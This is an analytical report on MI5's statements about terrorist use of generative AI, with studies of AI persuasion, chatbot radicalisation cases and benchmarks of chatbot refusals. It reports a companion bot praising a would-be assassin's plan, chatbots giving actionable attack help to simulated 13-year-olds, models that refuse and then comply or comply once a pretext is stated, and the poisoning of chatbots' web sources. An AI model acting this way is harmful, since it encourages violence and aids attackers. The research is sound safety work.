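# MI5's public assessments of how terrorists and extremists misuse generative AI

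## What MI5 has said about terrorists and AI, 2023 to 2026

MI5, formally the Security Service, is the United Kingdom's domestic intelligence agency. It investigates terrorism, espionage and other covert threats inside the country, alongside the police, who make the arrests. Sir Ken McCallum has been its Director General since 2020. In most years he gives a speech called the annual threat update, the main source of MI5's public assessments. MI5 also houses the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which sets the national terrorism threat level, according to MI5's *Threats and Advice*. The five levels, from lowest to highest, are LOW, MODERATE, SUBSTANTIAL, SEVERE and CRITICAL. In May 2026 the level was SEVERE, meaning an attack is highly likely, according to ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), a page of official counter-terrorism advice. McCallum still described an attack as highly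 likely that October.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A chatbot is a generative AI system that a user talks to in ordinary language, and a companion bot is a chatbot with an invented personality. Safeguards are the measures developers use to stop their models from giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for building a bomb. Developers train the models to refuse, filter what goes in and comes out, and monitor how people use them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, for example by presenting a dangerous question as a scene in a novel.

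### The statements in order

MI5's public warnings about terrorists and AI began in October 2023, when McCallum spoke alongside Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. McCallum warned that AI could help terrorists with bomb-making and propaganda, and called it "unwise" to rely on safeguards to prevent this. He made these remarks between two of his regular speeches. He gave what he called "our annual public update" in November 2022, in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), and the next came in October 2024, according to The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?*. The 2023 warning was about what might happen, but outsiders can check its point about safeguards more easily than any of McCallum's other claims, since anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot.

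A year later, McCallum did not mention terrorists using AI in his speech of 8 October 2024, published in full as MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024). Its only passage on AI concerns MI5's own use of the technology "to detect threat amongst an avalanche of information". The omission is a little odd, because so much of the speech was about the internet. McCallum spoke of lone individuals "indoctrinated online" and of propaganda made by people with a good grasp of online culture. He also cited a man from Coventry who was jailed for life for designing a 3D-printed armed drone for Islamic State. MI5 may have had little to report about AI that year, or may have preferred not to report it. Either way, its public warnings about AI did not escalate steadily from year to year.

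On 16 October 2025 McCallum returned to the subject, this time in the present tense, saying that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and the reconnaissance of targets (MI5, 2025). Reconnaissance here means studying a place or person before an attack, such as entrances, guards and daily routines. That sentence was all McCallum said about terrorists and AI that day. The speech was mainly about Russia, Iran, China and terrorism in general, and reporters covered it that way. *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025) opened with a 35 percent rise in the number of people under investigation for possible work for hostile states.

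McCallum chose a different verb for governments. State actors, he said in the next sentence, "exploit AI to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks". So states exploit and terrorists try. Two weeks earlier an attacker had struck the Heaton Park synagogue in Manchester, and McCallum began the speech with that attack, but he drew no link between it and AI. (In 2025 and again in 2026 he raised a separate concern, that autonomous AI systems might one day slip out of human control, with no terrorist involved.)

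McCallum gave the fullest statement on 13 October 2026 at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. He said that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and their "attack methodologies", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*. He added that drones with AI on board bring "a new twist", and talked about propaganda tailored to individual recipients. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest worry about misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons, perhaps even with new pathogens. He said that danger had not been realised, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026).

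According to CNN, McCallum also said that if governments fail to put effective guardrails around the technology, "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift in the AI era". In AI safety testing, uplift means how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet and other ordinary means alone. McCallum did not say that MI5 had seen any terrorist gain uplift.

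### How far the wording commits MI5

MI5's statements describe terrorists' use of AI as possible in 2023, attempted in 2025 and detected in 2026. The last step is smaller than it looks, because MI5 could hardly have known in 2025 that would-be terrorists "already try" to use AI unless someone had detected such attempts. McCallum might have been passing on what foreign services or researchers had seen. In 2026 he said "we've caught", which bases the claim on MI5's own casework.

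"Caught" is still a loose word. It could mean that police arrested someone and found chatbot conversations on a phone, that an investigator read the conversations while the suspect was still at large, or that MI5 learned of them from an informant. None of these would show that the AI system gave a useful answer. MI5 caught people *seeking* to exploit AI to *improve* their methods, which describes a man who asks a chatbot how to get past a building's security and gives up when it refuses, as well as one who gets a detailed plan.

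MI5's lists of how terrorists use AI differ between 2025 and 2026. Weapons research, one of three items in 2025, is not named among the things that MI5 caught terrorists doing in 2026, though "attack methodologies" is broad enough to cover it. In 2025, propaganda was listed as something that would-be terrorists try to make with AI. The 2026 reports mention it as something that AI can produce, without saying that terrorists have used AI to make it. This change may not mean much, since a speechwriter may have been avoiding repetition. Still, MI5 has not announced catching terrorists making propaganda with AI. McCallum's sentence about people caught covers only reconnaissance and attack methods.

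Some press reports make it seem that MI5 has said more about terrorism than it has. In the summary at the head of Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026), terrorists are "already exploiting AI for attack capabilities", which presents an attempt as a success. McCallum used the word "supercharging" about the contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, but CNN opened its report with a warning that AI could supercharge a wide array of threats from states and terrorists.

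In the statements from 2023 to 2026 that MI5 published or journalists reported, McCallum did not say that AI had made an attack succeed or brought a plot closer to succeeding. In 2025 he said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, but he did not say whether AI played a part in any of them.

The spread of chatbots also explains at least some of the shift from saying that terrorists "could" use AI to saying that they had been "caught" using it. Chatbots were new to most people in 2023 and ordinary by 2026. People who plan attacks use the same phones and apps as everybody else, so an investigator who searches a suspect's devices in 2026 should expect to find an AI system, much as an investigator in 2010 would have expected to find a search engine. The number of terrorists caught using AI would therefore rise even if AI gave them nothing that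 a search engine did not. Distinguishing ordinary adoption from a new danger requires evidence of uplift, and McCallum has offered none in public.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the 2026 speech McCallum also announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), whose job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre sits inside MI5 and, as Constantin reported, draws its experts from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for security risks; the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime; and the National Cyber Security Centre, which deals with the defence of computer networks.

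Testers at the AI Security Institute can find out whether a model will explain a dangerous procedure, but they do not know whether any terrorist has asked. MI5 may know that somebody asked, but be poorly placed to judge whether the answer would have worked. Intelligence officials call combining such evidence all-source assessment. Analysts use everything available on a question, including agents' reports, intercepted messages, police files, technical tests and published research, to reach one judgement.

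JTAC works in this way on terrorism, with staff from across government and the police. MI5 has a second centre for threats from states, and AITAC is the third. JTAC's work reaches the public as the threat level, a single word with a fixed definition that can be compared from year to year. Reports of AITAC's launch mention no such scale for AI. The threat level cannot be used to measure the threat from AI, because it estimates how likely an attack is from terrorism of every kind. It has risen one step from SUBSTANTIAL since the October 2024 speech, but there is no public evidence that AI contributed to the rise.

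When asked how the new centre would work, McCallum said that it would give government "a single version of the truth". Constantin takes the remark from Politico Europe. Without a shared assessment, different departments might bring ministers competing views. A department that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to understate the danger, while an agency that wants money or powers has a reason to exaggerate it. A minister given both estimates will probably choose the more convenient one.

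The drawback is that a single version may be wrong, with no rival estimate inside government to expose the mistake. MI5 is also not a neutral host, because its budget depends on how large the threat appears. Experts seconded from a body that tests AI models should help with this if they are free to disagree, but outsiders cannot know whether they are.

Some outside experts welcomed the centre. Farah Pandith, a specialist in countering extremism, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) that creative initiatives of this sort make sense. Her example of the threat, a newsreader that Islamic State supporters generated with AI, came from an American government document. She cited no case from MI5, and McCallum had not given one. AITAC appears to have published nothing of its own by early December 2026, so for now only the government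 can learn about terrorists' use of AI from its work.

### What kind of evidence a speech is

McCallum's statements rest on secret reporting, so outsiders cannot check them. He has not said in how many cases terrorists used AI. He has not named any suspect, plot or AI system, or said whether any of the people caught were charged.

MI5 has good, if limited, reasons for secrecy. It explains in *Threats and Advice* that it keeps most of its work secret to stay ahead of its adversaries. If MI5 revealed which chatbot a suspect had used and what they had typed, other plotters might work out how it found out. In the 2024 speech, McCallum gave a second reason, which is that MI5 must protect the identities of its human sources forever because they face people with "the capability and intent to do them lethal harm". Live investigations are a third reason. In October 2026 he declined to give details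 of an incident at RAF Fairford, an air base in the west of England, because inquiries were still under way.

These reasons explain the missing names much better than the missing numbers. MI5 regularly publishes counts. In 2024 McCallum said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017 and responded to twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran since January 2022. In the 2026 speech he put the arrests connected to Iran at more than 50. A count of terrorism investigations in which a suspect tried to use AI would expose no agent and no method. The public would learn more from even a rough count ("a handful", "dozens") than from the word "caught". Secrecy also doesn't prevent MI5 from citing cases that a court has dealt with. McCallum cited the Coventry drone case in 2024 and the convictions of six Bulgarians who had spied for Russia in 2025. He has not yet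 cited a British conviction as an example of terrorist use of AI.

MI5 may have no reliable count. An investigator may not record whether a suspect's map of a building came from a chatbot or a search engine. MI5's *Analysing intelligence* says that the intelligence it gathers "often does not show the full picture". In 2024 McCallum described hundreds of fragmentary leads arriving each month. He also said that "talk is cheap" in the dark corners of the internet, and that telling real plotters from armchair extremists there is exacting work. So some of the people caught trying to exploit AI might never have attacked anybody, and others may be using it without MI5 noticing.

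MI5's word alone should not settle a factual question about what it says in a speech. It gave false evidence to three courts in a legal battle with the BBC, even though evidence to a court carries formal duties of accuracy that a speech to invited guests does not. McCallum accepted in the 2025 speech that judges had "justly criticised" MI5, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an opinion piece about Russia and Iran in the left-wing daily Morning Star, makes a less serious criticism. It complains that the evidence for his claims is always "too sensitive to share" and that the security services have publicised bogus evidence before, but it proves nothing about AI.

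Still, the modesty of these statements makes them somewhat more credible. McCallum said that terrorists were seeking to improve their methods, and that the worst danger had not come about. He could have claimed that AI was already making terrorists more dangerous. Nobody outside government could have disproved that, and it would have helped to justify the new centre he was launching in the same speech. Someone inclined to exaggerate would usually have made the stronger claim. It seems reasonable to believe that MI5 has found terrorists trying to use AI, and to withhold judgement on how many there were and how well it went until somebody produces evidence.

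The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament could make some of this detail public without revealing secrets. Its members, who are MPs and peers, take classified evidence from MI5 in private and publish reports with the sensitive passages removed. The committee could ask how many cases the word "caught" refers to, and whether AI made a difference in any of them. It is unclear whether the committee has added any public detail to what McCallum has said.

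## AI-made propaganda and chatbots in the radicalisation of young people

Generative AI could help draw people into terrorism by two routes. Propagandists can use it to make videos, posters and translations, or a chatbot can talk directly with someone at risk and encourage them. In a 2026 speech, McCallum warned of material "tailored to the individual" (LADbible, *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat*, 2026), which fits the first route. Press reports of the speech mention no warning about companion bots, although the best-known British case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker involved one.

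### Propaganda made for other people

Ten years ago, a terrorist group that wanted to publish a polished video in five languages needed an editor, a narrator and several translators who shared its cause and could keep a secret. One supporter with a laptop can now use AI to do most of that work in an afternoon. Small groups and lone enthusiasts probably gain the most, since Islamic State at its height had its own media department and did not need AI. A supporter can also ask for ten versions of a message, including one for a teenager who plays war games and another for a man who is angry about Gaza.

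Platforms find new versions harder to catch. When a moderator identifies a terrorist video, software turns it into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, which platforms share with one another. They can then block further uploads of the video by matching the hash, even if the copy is slightly cropped or compressed. A version with a new face, voice and background has a hash that nobody has recorded, though its message may be the same word for word. The platform then has to rely on software that classifies posts by their meaning, which makes more mistakes.

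This would matter more if platforms reliably removed content that is easy to detect. *National security* (2025), by Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, describes a Facebook account that openly declared its link to Islamic State and posted a diagram of the deadliest places to stab a person. The user did not need AI to get the post past Facebook, and it stayed up for at least a month even though someone had reported it. Hall, a lawyer whom the government appoints to report on how the terrorism laws work, pointed out that the text contained obvious words for an automatic filter to catch, such as "knife" and "stabbing".

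The AI newsreader that Farah Pandith mentioned in her comments on MI5's new centre appeared after gunmen attacked a concert venue near Moscow in March 2024. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, supporters of Islamic State showed it in a helmet and combat fatigues and broadcast it on a platform affiliated with the group. It was part of News Harvest, a programme made with AI. The supporters imitated a television bulletin without a studio or a presenter willing to show his face. Pandith did not say that the programme had recruited anybody.

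Counts of AI-made propaganda are old or partial. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms find terrorist content, reported in November 2023 that it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist channels. That figure covers one monitor's collection in the first year of widespread chatbot use, so it does not show how much of this material exists in 2026 or what share of all propaganda it makes up. Counting also gets harder as AI tools become common, because a supporter may use them only to clean up a video's sound or translate its subtitles, and it is not obvious whether a monitor should count the result.

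A bigger doubt is whether a shortage of material ever held propagandists back. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Online Content or Online Emotion* (2026) cites research by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, on Russian interference in Britain. The Kremlin still makes its own content, but it increasingly puts its effort into amplifying angry posts by real British users, for instance by having bots repost them. Russia can afford all the writers and video editors it wants. If it still finds attention scarcer than content, AI that makes content cheaper may help terrorists less than the falling cost suggests. AI could also help terrorists win attention by running accounts that repost and reply, but that is a different danger from a flood of new videos.

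### Does tailoring make propaganda more persuasive?

McCallum's phrase about tailored material implies that a message works better on the person it was written for. The largest experiments so far only weakly support this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Comparison groups had no conversation or read a short written argument instead.

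Conversations with the chatbots moved opinions between 41 and 52 percent more than a written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Personalisation, which meant giving the model information about the participant or training it to use such information, added less than one point on average. Telling the model to use many facts and pieces of evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

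An earlier experiment found that tailoring had a larger effect. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either a human or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues was far larger and tested many more models, so its small estimate of the effect of tailoring deserves more weight. Neither experiment gave a model months of private messages, which a determined recruiter might have.

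Political opinion is also a poor measure of violent extremism, since someone who moves ten points towards a tax policy is no closer to hurting anyone. Researchers paid the adult participants to sit through an argument, whereas a teenager watching propaganda can close the app. Averages also hide the rare cases that matter most here. MI5 worries about a few people among millions, and a message that leaves almost everyone unmoved could still push one of them towards an attack.

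People may also be drawn into extremism by something other than argument, and Hall spent most of his July 2026 speech making this case. He said that emotion matters more than information, whether true or false, and that belonging and identity were key for two isolated young prisoners he had met that year. If Hall is right, the finding that personalised arguments add less than a point is not very reassuring, because a recruiter's advantage would come from being somebody's friend, and a companion bot can at least imitate a friend.

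### Chatbots that talk to the person at risk

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Companion bots are also designed to keep users company and play along with their stories, which further encourages agreement. If a user describes a plan to kill someone, a companion bot with weak safeguards may treat it as part of the story and respond warmly, whereas a friend might laugh, argue or ring the police. The bot is also available at any hour, and nobody else is in the conversation to object.

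On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when British troops shot hundreds of Indians. About three weeks earlier he had signed up to Replika, a companion app, and created a bot called Sarai, with which he exchanged more than 5,000 messages. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called his purpose of assassinating the Queen "very wise".

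Chail admitted an offence under the Treason Act 1842, as well as making threats to kill and having an offensive weapon. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a high-security psychiatric hospital. The court heard that Chail had become psychotic and believed he would be united with Sarai after death. But the judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and had acted on them, before he became psychotic. Chail had also tried to get near the royal family by applying to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards.

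So the chatbot, Sarai, does not seem to have given Chail the idea, though it may have kept him going. Nobody can know whether he would have dropped the plan if Sarai had told him it was mad. In December 2025 the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation described Sarai in one sentence as a chatbot that "encouraged a man to take a crossbow to Windsor". That description is fair but incomplete, and an audience hearing only that sentence would probably blame the bot more than the judge's findings support. Chail was also an adult, so his case is an awkward example of a chatbot radicalising a child.

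In a Telegraph article in January 2024, Hall described testing several chatbots on Character.AI, a website where users create characters for others to talk to. One presented itself as a senior Islamic State leader, professed its devotion to the group and tried to recruit him. A teenager could have had the same conversation without a human recruiter being involved. But Hall is a middle-aged barrister who went looking for extremist bots, so little can be learned from his conversations about how often young people come across them, or what happens when they do. In November 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. How well this restriction works depends on how well the company can tell a user's age.

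It is unclear whether any British court has since dealt with a case like Chail's. Hall was still using it as his example four years after the event. He mentions no chatbot in his accounts of the two young prisoners he met in 2026.

An ordinary chatbot might also pass on propaganda even if nobody designed it to. In December 2025 Hall quoted Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on a network linked to Russia that published large numbers of fake stories before Australia's election that year. The network intended the stories to be picked up by programs that collect text from the web for chatbots to use. In tests, nearly 17 percent of chatbots' answers amplified the false stories. Terrorist groups could in principle copy the technique, though they would have to get their material past developers who have strong reasons to filter it out.

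Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which chatbots talked people out of false beliefs. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 then responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and remained lower two months later. In follow-up work, the same researchers found that the model persuaded people mainly by using facts and evidence, and that the effect disappeared when they stopped it from doing so.

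Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version had almost the same effect, so its safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs.

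These experiments make it hard to treat chatbots as either a cause of radicalisation or a cure for it, because much of their effect depends on who writes their instructions. On companion sites, users often write the instructions themselves, and a young man who wants to talk to an Islamic State commander is unlikely to choose a chatbot designed to correct false claims.

### Children in MI5's casework

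MI5's figures on young people measure different things. techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024) reports that 13 percent of the people MI5 was investigating for terrorism were under 18. In 2025 McCallum said that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children "under 17", or about 46 children. Arrest is a much later stage than investigation, so the two figures do not show a rise from 13 to 20 percent.

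McCallum may have misstated the age in his 2025 speech. He probably meant children aged 17 and under, because the youngest age group in the Home Office's arrest statistics is under 18. Later totals are almost useless for comparison. The Home Office counted nearly 1,900 terrorism arrests in the year to September 2025, and most were of people accused of supporting Palestine Action, a protest group that the government banned that summer. The share of children would therefore have fallen sharply even if police had arrested as many children as before.

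In October 2026 McCallum said that MI5 had recently investigated a "radicalised extreme right-wing 13-year-old" in Britain, and that what it learned had helped a foreign partner to prevent a lethal attack, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* (2026). MI5 had investigated someone that young before. In 2021 McCallum told reporters that the youngest person in its investigations was 13, as STV News reported in *Extreme right-wing terrorism ‘here to stay’, warns MI5 boss*. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so the current generation of chatbots was not what drew children of that age into extremism in 2021.

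McCallum did not blame AI for these cases. In MI5's published version of the 2025 speech, the passage on minors is in the terrorism section, while the one on AI comes near the end, after long sections on Russia, Iran and China. The 2026 reports follow the same pattern. McCallum said that extreme right-wing terrorism tends to "skew young" and that online activity drives it, and he discussed AI separately. LADbible's headline put a growing "terror AI threat" and children "as young as 13" in the same sentence, so someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that AI had radicalised the 13-year-old.

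### Does MI5 undersell recommendation algorithms?

McCallum did connect teenagers with recommendation algorithms, which choose what social media users see next. He referred to "polarizing algorithms" and to what they feed teenagers in their bedrooms, but Pandith called these references "brief nods" that undersell the danger. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that algorithms create echo chambers in which young people radicalise, and that they will increase terrorism and hate crime. She also thought governments had done far too little since 2001 to understand how children and adolescents come to hold extreme views.

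Pandith offered no figures for the effect of algorithms, but some evidence supports her. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, summarised the journalist Fraser Nelson's findings from the ranking code that X published. The code gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and a post that starts a debate 150 times the weight. People often reply because they disagree, so the ranking favours posts that annoy them. Hall also cited a study of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which found that the platform's ranking amplified hostile, emotional posts even though users said they would rather not see them.

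One of Hall's two young prisoners fits Pandith's account closely. The child said they were reading an ordinary political story on a common social media platform when the algorithm began to show them edgier and edgier material. They messaged some of the people who had made it, were invited to an extremist website within days, and eventually began to plan attacks. Hall cautioned "if they can be believed", because a prisoner has an obvious reason to blame the algorithm.

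The other young prisoner, by contrast, had developed an interest in a particular kind of violence entirely offline, fed it with information from the internet, and then looked for a forum devoted to it. Hall noted that people have exploited anger for years on bulletin boards and gaming platforms that have no recommendation algorithm. Stricter rules on recommendations might have helped the first child but probably not the second. In both accounts, the final steps involved other people, on an extremist website in the first case and a forum in the second.

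MI5 could also reply that it investigates people and does not regulate platforms, so a passing mention in a speech covering Russia, Iran, terrorism and AI is unsurprising. That answers the complaint about emphasis better than the one about understanding children. MI5's best answer on children is the Interventions Centre of Expertise, which McCallum announced in the 2025 speech. The centre sits in the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in London and brings together staff from the security agencies and other public services to work on cases involving adolescents, mental illness and other complex risks.

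The centre is meant to get young people the right support early enough that MI5's "expensive and scarce" capabilities are not needed and fewer children end up in national security prosecutions. The BBC called the announcement a "long overdue acknowledgement" that many cases which look like terrorism may involve other factors. This approach fits what Hall saw, since his two prisoners were both isolated and a social worker can do more about isolation than an investigator can. McCallum did not say how many people the centre employed, how many children it had helped or how anyone would judge whether it was working.

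## AI in attack planning, from reconnaissance to biological weapons

McCallum said in October 2026 that MI5 had caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI, referring to people planning attacks. A plot usually has five stages: choosing a target, researching it and the means of attack, acquiring materials, building or preparing a weapon, and carrying out the attack. A chatbot supplies information, so it can save a plotter the most effort in the first two stages and the least in the last.

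### Where a chatbot could save effort

A chatbot can list possible targets and their busy times, though anyone can find the same information in an evening from maps and event listings. It helps more with research because it can translate a technical document, put it into plain English and answer follow-up questions, which could save a beginner days of reading. But according to MI5's *Countering terrorism*, plotters often also visit a site beforehand, and a chatbot cannot observe the site for them.

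Buying materials brings a plotter into contact with shops, banks and delivery firms, any of which may report them. Even an AI agent that shops online needs somebody's payment card and an address. Building a weapon takes practical skill, and a mistake can leave the plotter with a dud or kill them. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can suggest what went wrong, but it relies on the user's account. A chatbot cannot carry out the attack, which takes nerve, though it might strengthen someone's resolve, as Sarai may have done for Chail.

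Most of this help is irrelevant to the simplest attacks. MI5's list of terrorist methods begins with knives, blunt weapons and vehicles, which require little research. People also made petrol bombs and carried out reconnaissance long before chatbots existed. Mikka Lee Anderson, 24, had done both before a jury convicted him on 20 November 2026 of planning to attack a hotel in Hull that housed asylum seekers, according to The Straits Times' *UK man convicted of planning petrol bomb attack on migrant hotel* (2026).

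More ambitious plots leave more room for AI to help, but they also give the police more chances to intervene, as the *Annual Terrorism Threat Report 2025* (2026) from Pool Re, the reinsurer behind British terrorism insurance, points out. A beginner whom a chatbot encourages to try a complicated attack could be easier to stop than one who uses a kitchen knife.

### Using AI and being helped by it

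A chatbot gives a plotter uplift only if it helps more than the internet and other ordinary means would. A confident but wrong answer provides no uplift, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. To show that AI helped a plotter, an investigator would therefore need evidence that the answers were right, that the plotter acted on them, and that the plotter would have been slower or less successful without them. An investigator can use chat logs to establish whether the answers were right and sometimes whether the plotter acted on them, but the logs contain almost no evidence of how the plotter would have fared without the chatbot.

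Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 terrorist, extremist and other mass-violence cases by July 2026 in which, by the organisation's account, AI gave practical help. The organisation links these cases to more than 70 deaths, but AI did not necessarily cause them. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, counts only terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports at least eleven involving generative AI since the start of 2025. Both counts support MI5's claim that plotters try to use AI, and anyone can check the public records behind them.

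A chatbot's presence in a terrorism case can mean little, as one British prosecution shows. In August 2025 a 16-year-old from Merseyside rang the police to say he was planning an attack. He was obsessed with the man who had murdered three girls in Southport the year before. He had visited the town, taken photographs and downloaded an al-Qaeda manual, and police found a bag of knives. His phone held notes for a copycat attack and poems in honour of the murderer. Counter Terror Business' *Teenager inspired by Southport attack pleads guilty to terrorism offences* reports that ChatGPT is believed to have written the poems.

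So AI probably contributed the verse. The boy got his manual from al-Qaeda and made his own trip to Southport. He pleaded guilty to four offences of possessing terrorist documents, according to the CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, and in March 2026 a judge gave him a three-year youth rehabilitation order. A count of terrorism cases involving AI could include his, and readers would probably assume he had used AI for something more serious than poetry.

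No British trial of 2025 or 2026 appears to have made public a plotter's chatbot conversations about how to carry out an attack. The fullest record comes from Las Vegas, where police published an account of what Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, had asked ChatGPT. On 1 January 2025 he shot himself in a truck loaded with explosives outside the Trump International Hotel, and the truck blew up, slightly injuring seven people. The FBI described the case as a suicide, so it is an imperfect comparison with terrorism.

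Livelsberger asked how to set off explosives and what laws applied to buying the materials. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account is plausible because governments publish the rules on what people may buy, and sellers and hobbyists describe the products. He could have found much the same material in pieces with a search engine, and ChatGPT probably saved him some hours of sorting through it.

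He also had military training that few suspects in Britain would have. The police could read his questions in his own words in the logs, which showed that he had planned the explosion and what he was unsure about. The police could not tell from the logs whether he would have failed without the answers.

The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had also asked a chatbot about explosives, according to an FBI affidavit. Prosecutors alleged that a second man had shipped him large quantities of the ingredients and stayed at his house to experiment with them. The second man died in custody before trial. If the allegation is true, the bomber had another person's help with the hardest stages.

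Armed groups abroad provide better evidence that AI helps attackers. ICCT describes Cambridge University research based on interviews with militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said that they use chatbots "a lot", including to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics. They may be boasting, but they already had weapons, places to practise and experienced comrades, so a good answer was more useful to them than to a teenager alone at home. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the al-Qaeda-aligned group behind the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand.

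A plotter who consults a commercial chatbot also leaves a record with the company. OpenAI staff flagged the account of the person later accused of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the attack. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. Dominic Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, thinks that the authorities stop most far-right plots because the plotting takes place online. In *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, Adler (2026) complains that McCallum left this out of his speech. If he is right, using chatbots will get some plotters caught, provided that companies pass on what they see.

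### How often chatbots refuse

In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and signalled an interest in violence before asking for help. They ran 18 scenarios set in the United States and Europe, including school shootings, knife attacks and assassinations.

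AI Productivity's *Study* reports that 18.9 percent of the 720 responses collected were direct refusals and 75.8 percent gave actionable help. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused in more than half of cases. Several companies told CNN that they had since improved their products. Meta said it had put a fix in place, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models.

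Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test also measured chatbots' willingness to help much better than it measured how much their help would add to an attacker's capabilities. For example, ChatGPT was marked down for giving campus maps to a would-be school shooter. A chatbot should not give maps to a boy who has just hinted at a massacre, but universities usually publish their campus maps online.

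Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift directly. Its benchmark, published in July 2026, put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, each as a single question with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal and then gave the content. Changing only the user's stated reason for asking raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but a much smaller share in some less obvious categories, probably because developers had prepared for the obvious questions.

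As a baseline, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person would find in a similar time. They judged that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond that. This comparison, which the CCDH test lacked, is a serious answer to the objection that everything is on the internet anyway. But the testers only graded text, and nobody tried to act on it. The result therefore shows that models can give a plotter more than a search would, but not how much further the plotter would get.

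The averages don't describe the chatbots that most people use, either. Only four of the 27 models were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through a developer's service. Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two others, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate from 57 to about 61 percent.

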